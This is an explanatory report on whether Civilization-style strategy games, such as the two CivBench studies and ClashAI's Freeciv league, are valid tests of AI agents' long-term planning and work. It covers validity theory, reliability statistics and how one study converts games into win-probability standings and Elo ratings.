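# Are strategy games such as Civilization valid tests of long-term planning and of the work AI agents do?

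## The claim that Civilization tests an AI's ability to plan and work

Civilization is a series of turn-based strategy games, begun in 1991, in which each player leads a people from its first settlement to the age of spaceflight. In recent years several research groups have had language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and respond in text) play these games or free imitations of them. Some of the people who build these tests treat a good result as a sign that a model can plan over long periods, and a few also connect it with real work. The tests are appealing because a model can finish a game in a few hours, while a company that tried a model on a year-long project would have to wait a year for the result.

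### What happens in a game

A player starts Civilization with a settler, a warrior and a map that is almost entirely hidden. The settler founds a city, which uses food, gold and building capacity from the surrounding land to produce one thing at a time: a scout, a soldier, a library, another settler. After the player has given orders to every unit and city, the rivals move and the next turn begins. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) turned Civilization VI (2016) into a test for AI models. A game of this version can run past 300 turns on a map of roughly 4,000 hexagonal tiles.

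Most choices turn out well or badly only much later. To found a second city, for example, the player must build a settler. This occupies the first city for several turns, during which it can't build soldiers or a library, and the city loses some of its people when the settler leaves. The player is worse off at first, but the new city brings in its own food and research and can build more settlers, so the gain grows with every turn. Andrews and colleagues gave their models written advice with a rough timetable of two cities by turn 40, three by turn 60 and four by turn 80. They warn that a player with three cities at turn 100 will struggle to catch one with five. Research involves a similar trade-off. The game has 67 technologies and the player studies one at a time, so starting early on iron weapons delays something else.

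Players also act on partial knowledge. They see only the land near their own units and cities, and a "fog of war" hides the rest, including most of what their rivals are building. Rivals trade, form alliances, spread religions and invade. In Civilization VI a player can win by science (completing a series of space projects), culture (drawing enough tourists), domination (capturing every rival's original capital), religion (converting the other civilizations) or diplomacy (collecting points, largely through votes in a world congress), or by having the highest score when the turns run out. A player who focuses only on research may lose to a neighbour whose progress towards a culture victory went unnoticed.

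People who build these tests often cite the size of the game. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses Freeciv, an open-source game in the style of Civilization, and estimates that the number of possible actions grows from about 10^4 at the start to 10^166 late in the game. The number is so large because choices multiply, so twenty units with ten possible moves each already give 10^20 combinations. This shows that no computer could check every option, but it is much weaker evidence that the game requires foresight, because many of those combinations differ only in details such as which hill a worker mines first.

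### How a language model plays

In the Civilization projects, the model receives text and acts through tools, which are named commands that another program runs for it, instead of looking at a screen and clicking a mouse. An *agent* is a model that works this way, repeatedly using tools and choosing its next action based on the results. The *harness* is the software around the model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which actions it can take.

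Andrews and colleagues give the example of turn 87 in a game where an agent plays the Scythians. One tool call returns a few lines of text with the agent's gold, research and rank (second, behind Babylon). Another lists its units and a barbarian warrior three tiles from an unguarded settler. The agent orders a mounted archer to shoot, and the tool's output shows that the warrior has lost 47 of its 100 health points. The agent then deals with its remaining units and its cities, and ends the turn by writing a diary entry with its plans to finish off the barbarian next turn and found a city the turn after. A full game takes thousands of such calls.

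The harness consists of 76 tools, code that turns the game state into text, a diary with five fields, and a playbook of more than 200 lines that includes the timetable for founding cities. It probably matters a good deal. Of 19 development runs that the team carried out before this harness was ready, only four reached a natural end. The team points out that those runs were not a controlled comparison, but they are a reason to attribute any result to the model and its harness together.

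In *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), models set strategy in Civilization V (2010) but do not move units. Each turn, the model receives a written report, picks the kind of victory to aim for, chooses technologies and policies, and sets 34 numerical weights, such as how eagerly to found cities or how readily to attack. The built-in AI, meaning the rule-based computer player that comes with a game or (as here) with a popular modification of it, then carries out the strategy. The researchers compare this with the position of human decision-makers, who often lack exact control over how others execute their decisions. They say they are measuring the combination of model, harness and built-in AI.

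### Three projects named CivBench

Both of these teams named their project CivBench, as did ClashAI, a website that runs an online league in which models play Freeciv against each other. The rest of this report uses the labels in the first column to tell the projects apart.

| Label | Game | What the model does | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Civilization V study (Chen and colleagues, April 2026) | Civilization V, with a community modification | Sets the strategy, which the built-in AI carries out | Other models and the built-in AI, eight players to a game |
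| The Civilization VI study (Andrews and colleagues, September 2026) | Civilization VI | Plays the whole game through 76 tools | The built-in AI |
| ClashAI's Freeciv league | Freeciv | Plays matches of 200 turns, with two minutes for each turn | Another model |

*CivWorldBench* (2026), a separate project despite its name, uses Freeciv worlds mainly to test how well models forecast events and the effects of interventions.

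The two studies are recent, but the models they tested are already out of date. The Civilization V study covered models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and the Civilization VI study covered Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5. By October 2026, McPheeters (2026) was testing GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*. Results from games can become outdated within months. In a report for the research group Epoch AI, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Simon Chen (2026) describes a card game that leading models could barely beat a few months earlier. They now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Other games remain difficult for longer. McPheeters gives each model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, and the best model's programs win only 7% of their games against three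 of the strongest human-written programs.

### A short history of games as AI tests

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016. Both players see the whole board in chess and Go, but later systems took on games with hidden information or negotiation. DeepMind's AlphaStar mastered StarCraft II in 2019, and Meta's Cicero reached human level in 2022 at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Civilization proved harder. When Qi and colleagues released CivRealm in 2024, neither language models nor agents that learned by trial and error made much progress in the full game, but by 2026 agents were finishing whole games. Researchers also still build specialized systems. According to *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026), an article on the Polish technology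 site CHIP, Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego in training and then beat a four-time world champion with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Deep Blue could only play chess, but the language model that plays Civilization can also answer a customer's email, so the step from playing a game to doing a job looks much shorter than it did in 1997.

### What agentic work is

Agentic work is paid, multi-step work that someone could give to an AI agent. One example is maintaining software. When a user reports a fault, the maintainer has to read the report, find the responsible code, reproduce the problem, change the code and run the tests. The change may then break something for another user, who complains three weeks later. Another example is managing a company's customer accounts. The account manager answers questions and negotiates renewals, but also has to notice when a customer stops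 using the product, because the customer is unlikely to tell them.

Both jobs resemble Civilization in that consequences arrive late, important facts stay hidden until someone looks for them, and other people have plans of their own. Evidence is also thinnest for long jobs. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu wrote in *CEO-Bench* (June 2026) that agents were becoming proficient at short, isolated tasks in software engineering and customer service, but that the mix of skills needed for long, uncertain undertakings remained largely untested. A 300-turn game looks like a cheap way to test that mix.

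### Demand, measurement and prediction

People who describe Civilization as a test of planning or of work tend to run three different claims together.

One claim is that playing Civilization well takes long-term planning, adaptation and the handling of hidden information. The rules partly support this, as the example of the second city shows. But how much planning a player needs also depends on the opposition, and a player could beat weak enough rivals without much of it.

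The measurement claim is that a better score reflects more of those abilities. This can be false even if the game requires all of them. Two agents that plan equally well might get very different scores because one has a better harness, read more strategy guides in training, or started on richer land. The Civilization VI study does not treat its main score as a measure of strategic competence because it merges many parts of the game into one number.

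Another claim is that a higher score in the game predicts better performance at work. Establishing this requires results from both the game and work for the same models. A game might measure planning perfectly and still predict little about customer service, if what holds agents back there is something else, such as a poor grasp of the refund policy. Scores might also predict performance at work even if the game doesn't measure planning, only because newer and larger models do better at nearly everything. In that case, a spelling test might predict it just as well.

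### Who claims what

Matan Halevy, the founder of ClashAI, writes that static benchmarks measure isolated abilities, whereas his site measures how agents behave over a sustained stretch against opponents. The site lists long-horizon planning among the things its Freeciv matches test, which makes the game a proxy for an ability that is hard to measure directly. Halevy prefers live environments because incentives play out over time, players can't undo their trade-offs, opponents learn and the stakes matter. These are good reasons to accept that the game demands planning, but they leave open whether the winner of a given match won by planning. The site also offers the league to teams evaluating models, promising to show them what ordinary benchmarks miss. It gives the example of two models with the same benchmark scores, one of which builds armies while the other avoids war and heads for space.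 That is a real difference in style, but a company couldn't use it to choose a model for processing invoices.

In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), Liam Wilkinson argues that governing means holding a goal across hundreds of decisions and noticing when the world has changed, and that Civilization requires the same. A health policy that looks brilliant today, for example, might cause a housing crisis in fifteen years. Wilkinson works on AI for governments at the Tony Blair Institute and is a joint first author of the Civilization VI study. He had earlier written a quiz of 3,497 multiple-choice questions on British law and procedure. When GPT-5 scored 99.26% on it, he concluded that he had mistaken recall for reasoning. He is surely right about the quiz, but it doesn't follow that the game succeeds where the quiz failed, and his case for the game rests mostly on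 its likeness to governing. Part of that likeness is literal, since the agent reaches the game through the Model Context Protocol, the same standard connection it uses to query a database or work on code. The academic paper that followed in September is far more restrained. Andrews and colleagues present their 23 games as a pilot, decline to rank the models, and say only that similar failures may arise in other settings where an agent has to ask for information.

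Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit link to employment in *Digital Player*, from the games company NetEase. They start from the idea of "digital employees", such as analysts, teachers and programmers, and apply it to a game by presenting an agent that plays Unciv, another free game in the Civilization style. Like Qi and colleagues before them, they say that the rules closely mirror the workings of human societies. At most, this is a claim about what the game demands of players. They offer the game as a place to develop human-like agents, but present no evidence that an agent that plays well would also do an analyst's job well.

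Some people who have AI models play games make only modest claims about the results. In September 2026, an enthusiast with the username CozyBlaze got GPT-6 Astra to complete the puzzle game Portal with 3,336 tool calls, but said that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

Chen and colleagues, who studied models playing Civilization V, are also careful. They define strategic capability within the game, as the ability to convert decisions into chances of winning in long multiplayer games, and they warn readers not to overgeneralize the results to real-world competence. Their ethics statement nevertheless advises against using similar agents for real-world decisions at this point, partly because of how the models played. Some committed almost entirely to one route to victory, many changed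 course only when they were already losing, and a few fixated on nuclear weapons. This advice is also an inference from the game to the world. It probably needs less support than the inference that models that play well will do well in the real world, since a needless warning usually does less harm than a bad recommendation. But anyone who accepts the advice for this reason also accepts that conduct in Civilization is some guide to conduct elsewhere.

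## How to judge whether a test is a valid proxy

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they give people tests and infer these qualities from the answers. Since the 1950s they have worked out what evidence such an inference needs, and AI researchers have begun to apply the same standards to their own tests.

### One score, several claims

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a test score. Suppose a model wins eight of ten games of Civilization VI against the built-in AI. This is good evidence that it would usually beat the same opponents again, weaker evidence that it plans well over long periods, and weaker still that it could run a building project. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether Civilization is a valid test without saying what the score is supposed to show. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in *Construct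 Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick applied the same principle to samples of work and realistic simulations in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), so even a lifelike test needs evidence for what its scores are taken to show.

Four terms are often used to describe validity. A test has *face validity* if it looks right, as Civilization does to people who have managed a budget. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) discourages the term and compares relying on appearance to judging a car's speed by its colour. *Construct validity* is how well a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure (the *construct*), such as long-term planning. *Criterion validity* is how closely the score tracks a separate result that people care about (the *criterion*), such as the share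 of projects an agent finishes on time. *Ecological validity* is how relevant the test is to real settings, with their interruptions, vague instructions and impatient customers.

A test can predict a criterion even if nobody knows which ability it measures. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still care about their scores on a block test if those scores predict good work. Similarly, a company could use Civilization to choose an agent for processing invoices if the better players reliably made fewer mistakes with invoices. But the company would learn little about which agent to choose for negotiating with suppliers. Cronbach and Meehl argue that people have to rely on more general constructs to predict performance in new situations. Whether Civilization measures planning therefore matters for agents, because companies may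 move them from one kind of task to another.

Messick describes two ways a score can fail to reflect the ability a test is meant to measure. The test may leave out important parts of the ability, or the score may depend on something unrelated to it, which can make the test too hard for some and too easy for others. For example, difficult wording makes a knowledge test unfairly hard for poor readers, while a reading test is unfairly easy for someone who already knows the passage. Similarly, a poor harness can make Civilization unfairly hard for an AI agent, and strategy guides can make it unfairly easy.

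What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim, though. Messick notes that difficult wording is no longer a flaw if the test is meant only to predict performance in a job that requires reading. An agent that often sends badly formed commands will lose games for reasons unrelated to planning, but it would probably make similar errors when updating a customer database. This weakness might therefore make the game a worse measure of planning but a better predictor of work.

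Cronbach and Meehl describe several ways to find out what a test score reflects, and researchers could use them on agents. One is to watch how people do the test, which showed that a US Navy aptitude test drew on both spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. Watching agents is easy because the harness can record every command. Another method is to check whether the score changes when the ability does. The psychologist Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but not on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of planning. Researchers could similarly delete an agent's notes every 20 turns. If its results barely changed, success in the game would not depend much on the plans in those notes.

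Coaching can also help check whether a test is valid. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and improves their schoolwork, the test probably measures something that matters at school, but if only their scores rise, that is evidence against the test. A developer could likewise train a model on Civilization and see whether it also gets better at work such as maintaining software.

### From a game to a decision

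In 1990, researchers had guidance on how to collect many kinds of validity evidence, but less on which kinds a particular test needed. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, suggested starting from the interpretation of the test scores and working out what evidence it requires. In the later version of this approach, the person who proposes an interpretation writes out each step from the test to the conclusion, then checks the most doubtful steps. Cook and Hatala, writing for people who use simulations to assess doctors and nurses, describe four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Their readers are in much the same position as someone testing an agent on Civilization, because they usually care how well a trainee treats a simulated patient only as a guide to how the trainee will treat real ones.

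Scoring turns a game into a number. If a win scores one point and a loss scores zero, an agent that leads for 280 turns and then loses to a late culture victory gets the same score as one that never founds a second city. A finer scale would separate them, but researchers would have to decide how much a city is worth compared with a technology. To justify the score, they need to explain their scoring rule and show that the software applies it correctly. They could also ask experienced players to rank the recorded games and check whether the scores give a similar order. The Civilization V study includes some checks on the validity of its score.

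Generalization is the inference from an agent's results in the games it played to its average result over many more. An agent may win a game because its nearest rival was busy with another war. If all ten of its games used the same map, its results might also reflect that map. Researchers need repeated games on a planned mix of maps and opponents, and an estimate of how much the results vary. The Civilization VI study has fewer than six games per model, too few to rank the models.

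Extrapolation is the inference from performance in the game to performance at work. The most direct evidence for it would come from giving the same agents both the game and a real job, such as maintaining a set of software packages for six months, and comparing the results. The alternative is to argue that good players are good planners and that good planners do well at the job. Both claims need evidence, since the job may depend mostly on something other than planning. Similarity between the game and the job makes the extrapolation more plausible, but it can't show how strongly performance in one is related to performance in the other.

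The last step is the decision, such as letting an agent manage customer accounts without supervision. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but which doctors no longer widely recommend for screening. It often gives a high reading when there is no cancer, which leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it does find often doesn't help the patient. It is still useful for following patients after treatment. A Civilization score could likewise be accurate and still be a bad basis for deployment. An agent could rank first of five and still be too careless to handle refunds. The company would need to know what mistakes cost, what score is high enough, and whether it would learn more from a two-week trial on real accounts.

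In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane treats the interpretation of a score and its use as separate claims, so evidence for the interpretation does not by itself justify the use. He also observes that more ambitious claims tend to be more useful but are harder to support. For Civilization, the modest claim that a model plays well is fairly easy to check but useful to few employers.

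Strong evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence at another. Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996), in *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, divide assessment into eight links and argue that the weakest one limits the validity of the whole. They warn that strengthening the other links may be wasteful or even harmful. With Civilization, a research group might cut each game from 300 turns to 60 to run five times as many. The average score would be more precise, but the games would end before many of the slow consequences that made Civilization attractive as a test of planning. Running a thousand full games per model would avoid that problem but still provide no evidence about how well the models perform at work.

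One objection to Kane's approach is that it makes validity depend on evidence rather than truth. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013), a reply to Kane, gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed was released when things burned. They measured it and had evidence for their interpretation, so on Kane's account the interpretation seems to have been valid, although phlogiston doesn't exist. The objection is fair and is a reason to read "valid" as "well supported so far". This makes little practical difference to someone choosing an agent, since they can act only on the evidence they have.

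A failed prediction can also be hard to interpret. If the best Civilization players turned out to be mediocre project managers, the game might not measure planning, or planning might matter less to project management than people assume. Cronbach and Meehl add a third possibility, that the study did not test the prediction properly. This last possibility is a serious worry in comparisons of AI models.

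### Noisy scores hide real relationships

*Reliability* is how consistent an agent's score would be if it took the test again. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between agents. If a single game of Civilization has a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation in scores comes from luck. A reliable test isn't necessarily valid, because a harness that handicaps one model in the same way in every game would give consistent but misleading scores.

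Low reliability weakens any relationship between two sets of scores. Researchers usually express such a relationship as a correlation, written *r*, which is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in perfect proportion. The effect of noise follows a formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

Suppose the true correlation between skill at Civilization and success at project work is 0.6. The game has a reliability of 0.5, and the measure of work has a reliability of 0.7 because some agents happen to get easy projects. The expected observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.35. A researcher who saw that figure might dismiss the game as a weak predictor, even though much of the weakness came from noise in the two measures.

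If the games are equally informative and their luck is independent, averaging four games instead of using one raises the score's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the expected correlation from 0.35 to about 0.45. Even an unlimited number of games would raise the correlation only to 0.50, because the measure of work would still be noisy. A project that spends its whole budget on games will therefore soon gain little from each extra one.

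Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This is risky when they know the reliabilities only roughly. If they observed a correlation of 0.35 and wrongly believed the reliabilities to be 0.3 and 0.35, they would get 1.08, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. Smaller errors are more dangerous because they produce believable numbers.

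Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Cook and Hatala note that it is typically lower in groups whose members are alike. A set of games that easily separates a 2024 model from a 2026 model might therefore fail to separate this month's three leading models, which a buyer is more likely to be comparing.

### Few models prove little

The other reason is that most studies of this kind compare only a handful of models. Suppose a study tests seven models on both Civilization and real work and finds a correlation of 0.7. With so few models, a correlation could easily be that high by chance.

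The usual way to work out the uncertainty is the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation into a number whose errors follow roughly a bell curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.7, z is 0.867. The typical error of z, called its standard error, is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With seven models that is 1/√4, or 0.5. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −0.113 to 1.847. Converting these limits back into correlations gives a range of −0.11 to 0.95, so the results are compatible with both no relationship and an almost perfect one.

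With the same correlation, a study would need nine models to push the lower end of the interval above zero, and 41 to narrow the interval to between 0.50 and 0.83. The Civilization VI study had four models, and with that number even a correlation of 0.9 would have an interval from −0.45 to above 0.99. Noise would raise the number of models needed. If it reduced the observed correlation to 0.35, as in the example above, a study would need about 31 models before the interval excluded zero.

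These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if each model were independent evidence. Three versions of Claude probably resemble one another more than they resemble another company's model, so seven models from three companies provide less evidence than seven independent models would. To allow for this, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) resampled whole families of models when estimating the uncertainty of its correlations. Adding older models would enlarge the sample, but general progress between generations would inflate the correlation, so a convincing study would also need an inexpensive test of general ability for comparison.

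### What reviewers have found in AI benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, would struggle to meet these standards. In the largest review, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. Of these articles, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, so in the rest a reader could not easily tell a real difference between two models from luck. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

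The first figure is probably too high, because the reviewers counted as evidence an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate, since two people who reviewed the same 46 articles had an agreement score of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference articles up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published on their own. Still, nearly every article had at least one weakness.

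Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely and, if it has several parts, measuring each one separately. This advice applies directly to Civilization, because "long-term planning" could mean choosing a distant goal, working out the steps towards it, or sticking to it when something more urgent comes up. One final score can't show which of these an agent is good at.

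*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for judging the claims people base on benchmarks. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. We could reasonably infer that the system can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook. We would have much weaker grounds for inferring that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. The wider the gap between what researchers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. But a benchmark that fails to support the broad claim can still support the narrow one, which seems the right way to treat Civilization too.

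Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces the method to three questions: what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. NetEase's work on "digital employees", for example, has too little evidence connecting its tests to its claims.

Desai and colleagues tested in 2026 whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unusable rankings, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Test format also mattered. In one analysis, using the same scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as covering the same subject.

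One of Desai and colleagues' cases is BBQ, which is supposed to test for social bias. In one example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that simply reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Civilization could mislead in a similar way if people took its scores as a measure of planning when they mostly reflected how well a model follows instructions or uses tools. Desai and colleagues tested only tasks that a model completes in a single reply, not agents, and they did not separate specific abilities from general ability.

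Guidance on testing agents is at an earlier stage. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compiles 730 recommendations from 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, but leaves out agents because the field of agent evaluation has only recently begun to develop its own practices. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that agent evaluations systematically fail to support the productivity claims people use them to justify.

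## How a game becomes a score

Chen and colleagues checked their scores in the Civilization V study more carefully than most people who build game benchmarks do. The study is therefore a good example of how several hundred turns of play become a score such as 1503, and what that score means.

### The games

Seven language models played in 307 eight-player games. In most games, three models held two seats each, one with each of two versions of the harness, and the built-in AI held the other two seats. The researchers assigned civilizations at random because some are stronger than others.

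Every player relied on the same built-in AI to carry out its orders, so the models competed on strategy alone. *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same software, gives the example of a strategy called "LosingMoney". When a model chooses it, the built-in AI becomes less likely to enlarge its army and more likely to construct buildings that earn money. The model doesn't decide which building to construct in which city.

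To test whether the strategist matters when the built-in AI does the fighting and building, Chen and colleagues added a "null agent", which resets every strategic weight to its default each turn and picks technologies and policies at random. The built-in AI still moves its units competently. In 50 further games, four null agents played against four copies of the ordinary built-in AI. The null agent serves as a baseline, since a language model that does no better adds nothing.

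### Why wins and points fall short

The simplest score would be the share of games a model wins, but an eight-player game has only one winner, so this share is imprecise unless the model plays many games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 28 games with each version of the harness. A player of average strength would win three or four of them on average, but could easily win anywhere from one to six by chance. Win rates can also be imprecise in two-player games. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches in a strategy game for two models, but that these results were compatible with a true win rate as low as 59%.

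Even hundreds of games can leave a score imprecise. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 four-player games in which either a language model or the built-in AI chose the strategy for one player. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, played 983 of them. Its chance of winning was 2.65 percentage points lower than the built-in AI's, a gap that luck could easily explain. The reported significance level implies that the true difference could plausibly range from about 6.5 points worse to one point better. The choice of civilization mattered far more. Playing as Songhai raised a player's chance of winning by about 32 points, and playing as Babylon lowered it by 19.

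Agents that try to learn from their games also get little feedback. According to *SAGA* (2026), agents that play Freeciv get only one objective signal, the final score after hundreds of turns. They can't tell which decisions led to that score, so they repeat strategic mistakes from game to game.

Civilization V keeps a running score that combines measures such as population, cities, wonders, technology and military strength. The score is useful because it changes every turn, but it favors conquest, since a player who captures cities gains points for their people and buildings. Players have long complained that someone pursuing a space or diplomatic victory can win while behind on points. Chen and colleagues found that the score predicted winners reasonably well only in games that ended in conquest. A benchmark based on it would reward models for warfare even when they would have done better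 to stay at peace.

Win rate and score can rank players differently. In the 2025 games, both language models won slightly less often than the built-in AI but had slightly higher scores. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the researchers suspected that the models had trouble turning good positions into victories.

### Estimating each player's chance of winning

Sports statisticians get around this problem by training a model on thousands of past football matches, which lets them estimate a team's chance of winning at half-time from the score, the time left and the number of players sent off. Chen and colleagues did the same for Civilization. For every turn of every finished game, they recorded 23 facts about each player, such as how many technologies it was behind the leader, its share of the world's food, and how many wars it was fighting. They also recorded whether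 the player went on to win, so that a program could learn which positions tend to lead to victory. The 307 games with language models were not enough for this, so the training data also included the null agent's games and 194 games in which the built-in AI played against itself.

The researchers tried seven such programs, or estimators. The simplest one to follow is a logistic regression, which adds up the facts with a weight for each:

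ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₃x₂₃

Here *p* is the player's chance of winning, each *x* is one of the facts (measured in standard deviations from the average), and each *b* is a weight that the program learns. The largest weight, −0.69, was for missing technologies. Falling one standard deviation further behind in technologies, all else equal, multiplies a player's odds of winning by e^−0.69, or about one half. A 20% chance, or odds of one to four, would drop to 11%, or odds of one to eight.

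A weighted sum like this can't capture everything. Having twice as many soldiers as a neighboring player may matter a great deal in one game and very little in another. The final estimator is a small neural network that evaluates all eight players together and divides a total chance of 100% among them. It also accounts for how much of the game has passed.

The next step combines a few hundred estimates per player into one number for the game. Suppose that in a 300-turn game the estimator gives one player a 10% chance of winning at turn 100, 20% at turn 200 and 60% at turn 300. A rival's chances at the same points are 30%, 40% and 20%. Both average 30%, but Chen and colleagues give later turns more weight. If the weight is proportional to the turn number, the first player averages 38% and the rival 28%. They then divide each player's average by the strongest player's. If that is the first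 player, their standing is 1 and the rival's is 0.74. The real calculation uses every turn, and a further adjustment removes the advantage of playing a strong civilization.

Under this system, an agent that leads for 280 turns and then loses to a late culture victory gets much more credit than one that never founds a second city. That seems fair, but it also means that the standing partly rewards leading during the game, even if the agent doesn't win. In 146 of the 551 games, the player with the best average did not win. The researchers corrected the standings in those games in the winner's favour. They report that leaving out the correction did not change the top ten places in the final ranking.

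### How good are the estimates?

Chen and colleagues made three kinds of check, with names borrowed from psychology. For *predictive validity*, they tested how accurately the estimators identified the winner in games not used to train them. Given one record of a player who went on to win and one of a player who did not, the chosen estimator gives the future winner the higher chance about 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an estimator that uses only the in-game score. Another measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance of winning and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. The chosen estimator scores 0.079, compared with 0.109 for giving all eight players a one-in-eight chance on every turn.

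This is a real but modest improvement, and much of the uncertainty probably comes from the game itself. Early on, the eventual winner may look no different from the other players. The estimates improved as games went on.

The researchers tested *construct validity* by asking whether the estimators relied on things a sensible player would care about, and mostly they did. Missing technologies and policies lowered a player's estimated chances, while a high score and a large share of the world's cities raised them. But data on armies and current wars hardly affected the chosen estimator's accuracy, even in games that ended in conquest. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because the in-game score already reflects military success, and partly because the estimator uses data from only one turn at a time. That data can show that a player has 20 units, but not that the player had 40 units ten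 turns earlier and is losing the war.

The same limitation matters for a test of planning because a player who has just given up some growth to build a settler looks a little worse than one who hasn't, until the new city starts to make up for the lost growth. Giving later turns more weight reduces the problem, since most good investments will have produced their gains by then, but a position partway through a game can still be misleading.

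The researchers tested *convergent validity* by checking whether different estimators agreed. They did, with an average correlation of 0.925 between their final rankings of the players. This is weaker evidence than it looks because all seven estimators learned from the same games, and six of them from much the same facts, so most of them would probably share any blind spot. The agreement does show that the ranking doesn't depend much on which kind of estimator the researchers chose.

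"Predictive validity" here refers to predicting the winner of the same game. In the psychology of job selection, it usually means that a test predicts something outside the test, such as how well an applicant does the job a year later. Chen and colleagues' evidence supports the scoring step of the previous section's argument, because it shows that the standing is a reasonable summary of how close a player came to winning. Their analysis of how many games a rating needs supports part of the generalization step. Neither bears on extrapolation to work, because even an estimator that predicted the winner perfectly from the first turn would not show whether that winner could manage a customer account.

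### From standings to ratings

Each game produces a standing for eight players, but the researchers want one number for each model across all its games, even though different models faced different opponents. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each player *i* has a single fixed strength, written γᵢ, and that the chance of player *i* beating player *j* is:

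P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A computer then looks for the strengths that best fit all the results. Beating a strong opponent raises a player's estimated strength more than beating a weak one, so players don't all need to have met. To make the strengths easier to read, researchers often convert them to the Elo scale, which comes from chess, by taking 400 × log₁₀ γ and adding a constant. The formula then becomes:

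P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

where *R* is a player's rating. In the Civilization V study, the best setup had a rating of 1503 and the null agent had 1339. The difference is 164 points, and 164 / 400 is 0.41. Since 10^−0.41 is about 0.39, the chance is 1 / 1.39, or about 72%.

This is the chance that the better player ranks above the other when both are in the same game, not the chance of winning the game. Eight players with equal ratings would each rank above any particular rival half the time but win only one game in eight.

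Comparing players in pairs gives more results per game, since eight players make 28 pairs. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) describes a similar method for board games, based on the players' final places. But the 28 pairs contain much less information than 28 separate matches would, because one event can affect many of them. If one player collapses early, all seven rivals finish ahead of it, and the neighbour that took its cities may finish ahead of everybody.

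The ratings are relative to a chosen reference point. Chen and colleagues set the built-in AI at 1500. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking of language models across ten games, including chess and poker, run by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle, in which the weakest model is set at zero. A 1500 in one ranking therefore can't be compared with a 1500 in the other. No people played in the Civilization V study, so its ratings can't show whether a model plays like a beginner or an expert.

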